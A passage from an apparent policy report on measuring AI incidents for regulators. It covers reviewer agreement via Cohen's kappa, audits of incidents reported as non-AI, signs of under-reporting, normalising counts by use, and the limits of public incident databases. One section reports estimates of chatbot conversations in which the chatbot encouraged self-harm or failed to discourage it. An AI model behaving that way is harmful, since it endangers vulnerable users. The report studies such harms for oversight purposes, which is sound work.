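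### Asking two reviewers about the same file

All of these counts depend on people agreeing about which incidents involve AI. A regulator can test this by having two reviewers read the same file and independently choose the system's role from the short list on the reporting form.

The percentage of matching answers can be misleading when most incidents have nothing to do with AI. Suppose two reviewers read 100 files. Both find that AI contributed in 10 and that it did not in 78, and they disagree about the other 12, six in each direction. They agree 88% of the time. But each reviewer finds a contribution in 16% of files, so if they had assigned those answers at random they would still have agreed on about 73%:

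0.16² + 0.84² ≈ 0.73

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.73) ÷ (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.55

In recent studies of AI incidents, how well coders agreed depended on the question. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared two automated coders on incidents from public databases. Over three runs, their kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk and 0.86 to 0.92 for which organisation provided the AI system, but only 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation was using it.

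Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, had two people code incidents involving children. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for how the system had failed. Firm conclusions conventionally require more than 0.80, so the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional. The coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, a distinction that would matter a great deal to a company accused of either.

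Written rules seem to make incident labelling more consistent. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two people labelled about a fifth of 156 service incidents by root cause, settled their disagreements and rewrote the rulebook. A later check on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89, although with so few cases the true figure could be as low as 0.75. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), researchers used a language model to identify which work tasks were exposed to AI in each incident. Its kappa with their own answers rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after they refined its instructions. They retested it on the same 100 incidents, so its score on new ones would probably be lower.

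These studies all began with incidents that somebody had already connected to AI. Deciding whether AI contributed to a blackout at all is harder, so a regulator should expect lower agreement scores on its first attempt. If kappa is below about 0.67, the regulator should rewrite the definitions before using the counts to judge trends.

Reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants tended to assign causality to a human rather than an AI system even when both had made the same decision. Two reviewers with that tendency would both attribute an outage to operator error. The regulator can test for this tendency by giving reviewers some files in which engineers have already established the AI system's role through simulation.

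### Auditing incidents reported as not involving AI

The most direct way to measure recall is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of incidents that met the harm threshold but that organisations said did not involve AI. Auditors need the AI logs for these incidents too, so organisations must keep logs even when they find no connection to AI.

In an invented example, organisations report 1,000 incidents above the threshold in a year. They say AI may have contributed to 60, and investigators confirm 45 of those. Auditors then examine 200 of the other 940 and find that AI contributed to 4:

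missed cases ≈ 4 ÷ 200 × 940 ≈ 19

recall ≈ 45 ÷ (45 + 19) ≈ 70%

Because the estimate depends on four cases, the number missed could plausibly be from 5 to 47, which puts recall between 49% and 90%. Even if the auditors had found none, the rule could plausibly have missed up to about 14 cases. At ten hours per file, the audit would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

The regulator can learn more from the same effort by sampling some groups more heavily and weighting the results, as with small outages. Incidents marked "operator action" or "unknown" are good candidates, as are those at sites known to use AI tools.

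Auditors should not know how the organisation classified each file, so the sample should include some incidents that it reported as involving AI. Files without logs need their own category, because counting them as negative would reward the organisations that kept the worst records. If 20 of the 200 had no logs, AI might have contributed to between 4 and 24 of the sample, which scales to between 19 and 113 of all 940.

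### Signs of failure between audits

A full audit might happen only every year or two. In the meantime, the regulator can look for warning signs in the reports it already has.

| Sign | What may be wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The count jumps when the rule changes | The old rule missed incidents, or the new one brings in trivial ones | Apply both rules to the same three months of incidents |
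| Incidents cluster just below a cut-off | Staff choose low estimates or split incidents | Compare the estimates with outage maps or repair records |
| Many causes are "unknown" | Nobody is investigating, or the form lacks the right option | See how many are still unknown after the final report |
| Organisations file few corrections | Staff don't return to a report once they have filed it | Reinvestigate a sample and count the errors |
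| Most reports come from firms with the best logs | Other firms don't detect their own incidents | Compare what each firm records and how much it uses AI |

None of these signs proves that anyone broke the rule. A high share of "unknown" causes is normal in the first week and may mean that staff are being honest, so the regulator should track how the share falls as reports get older. A low correction rate is harder to excuse, because NERC's specialists revised something in all 13 emergency outage reports they re-examined. If organisations correct only 2% of their reports, many errors probably remain.

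Uneven logging needs particular care because it can make a firm that detects more of its incidents look worse than its competitors, as with Tesla's crash reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same bias in AI developers' counts of banned accounts and reported abuse, which partly reflect how much the developers spend on detection.

### Why counts need a measure of use

Differences in how much people use each system are another reason not to rank firms by their reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count combines:

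reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

In this invented comparison, the vendor with three times as many reports has the safer product:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 30 | 10 |
| Share of incidents reported | 90% | 50% |
| Estimated incidents | 33 | 20 |
| AI outputs that people acted on | 3 million | 200,000 |
| Incidents per million outputs | 11 | 100 |

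Mengesha and colleagues show how large the effect can be for chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from about 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in one public database rose from 2 to 12. Someone who saw only this sixfold increase would probably conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous to use.

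These estimates are rough because they apply figures from OpenAI to every company's chatbots. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per use fell, and a 10% chance that both were rising. In the remaining 32% of cases, the direction was unclear from the data. Total harm can grow even when harm per use falls, so a regulator should publish both.

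The model rule's quarterly returns cover harm with and without AI, but they should also record how much each organisation uses its AI systems. A utility could report the number of switching recommendations its operators accepted, or the number of poles a model inspected. A hospital could report the number of patients its software ranked. Even then, the regulator should compare tools used in similar conditions, since a tool that operators use only during storms will have a worse record than one they use every day.

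### What public AI incident databases can verify

Most public evidence about AI incidents comes from databases built largely from news stories. Contributors to the AI Incident Database mostly send in articles they happen to read, and human editors decide what to include. The database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. It takes articles from a news service that processes more than 150,000 a day, and language models pick out and classify the relevant ones.

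Neither database independently establishes what happened. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says that the database records public allegations and doesn't rule on every factual claim. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the OECD doesn't verify the accuracy or completeness of the articles the monitor uses, and that the monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents. A regulator can use an entry to confirm that a source made a particular allegation and when. Occasionally an entry also leads the regulator to a court filing or an official investigation, which is much stronger evidence.

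The databases are especially weak on the partial and disputed cases that a reporting trigger has to handle. The AI Incident Database uses a but-for test to decide what to include, though the AI system need not be the main cause. A newspaper story about a blackout will rarely mention a load forecast, so editors would have no reason to include the blackout. The database also excludes ordinary service outages, however many people they affect, unless a source documents serious consequences. Mengesha and colleagues expect both databases to favour sudden, dramatic harm reported in English over slow or widely spread harm.

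Counts of database entries can also mislead. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to appear as separate events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the number of incidents linked to a company can change when editors clean up old labels. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes an automated tool that records a reason for each decision, which helps staff trace errors, but the tool still misclassifies some incidents.

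Media attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that growing interest in AI adds entries, while journalists lose interest in failures as they become routine. The second effect is probably much larger, according to the paper, but nobody has measured either one well. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, avoids part of the problem by tracking each theme's share of coverage, which shows what journalists are writing about rather than how often harm occurs.

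A regulator can still use these databases to find cases that companies did not report. If a database lists a serious injury at a hospital that filed no report, the regulator has good reason to ask why. The regulator learns very little from the absence of an entry. The OECD plans to accept reports directly and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. The rulings and decisions would provide some findings that had been tested against evidence, though many would arrive years after the incident.
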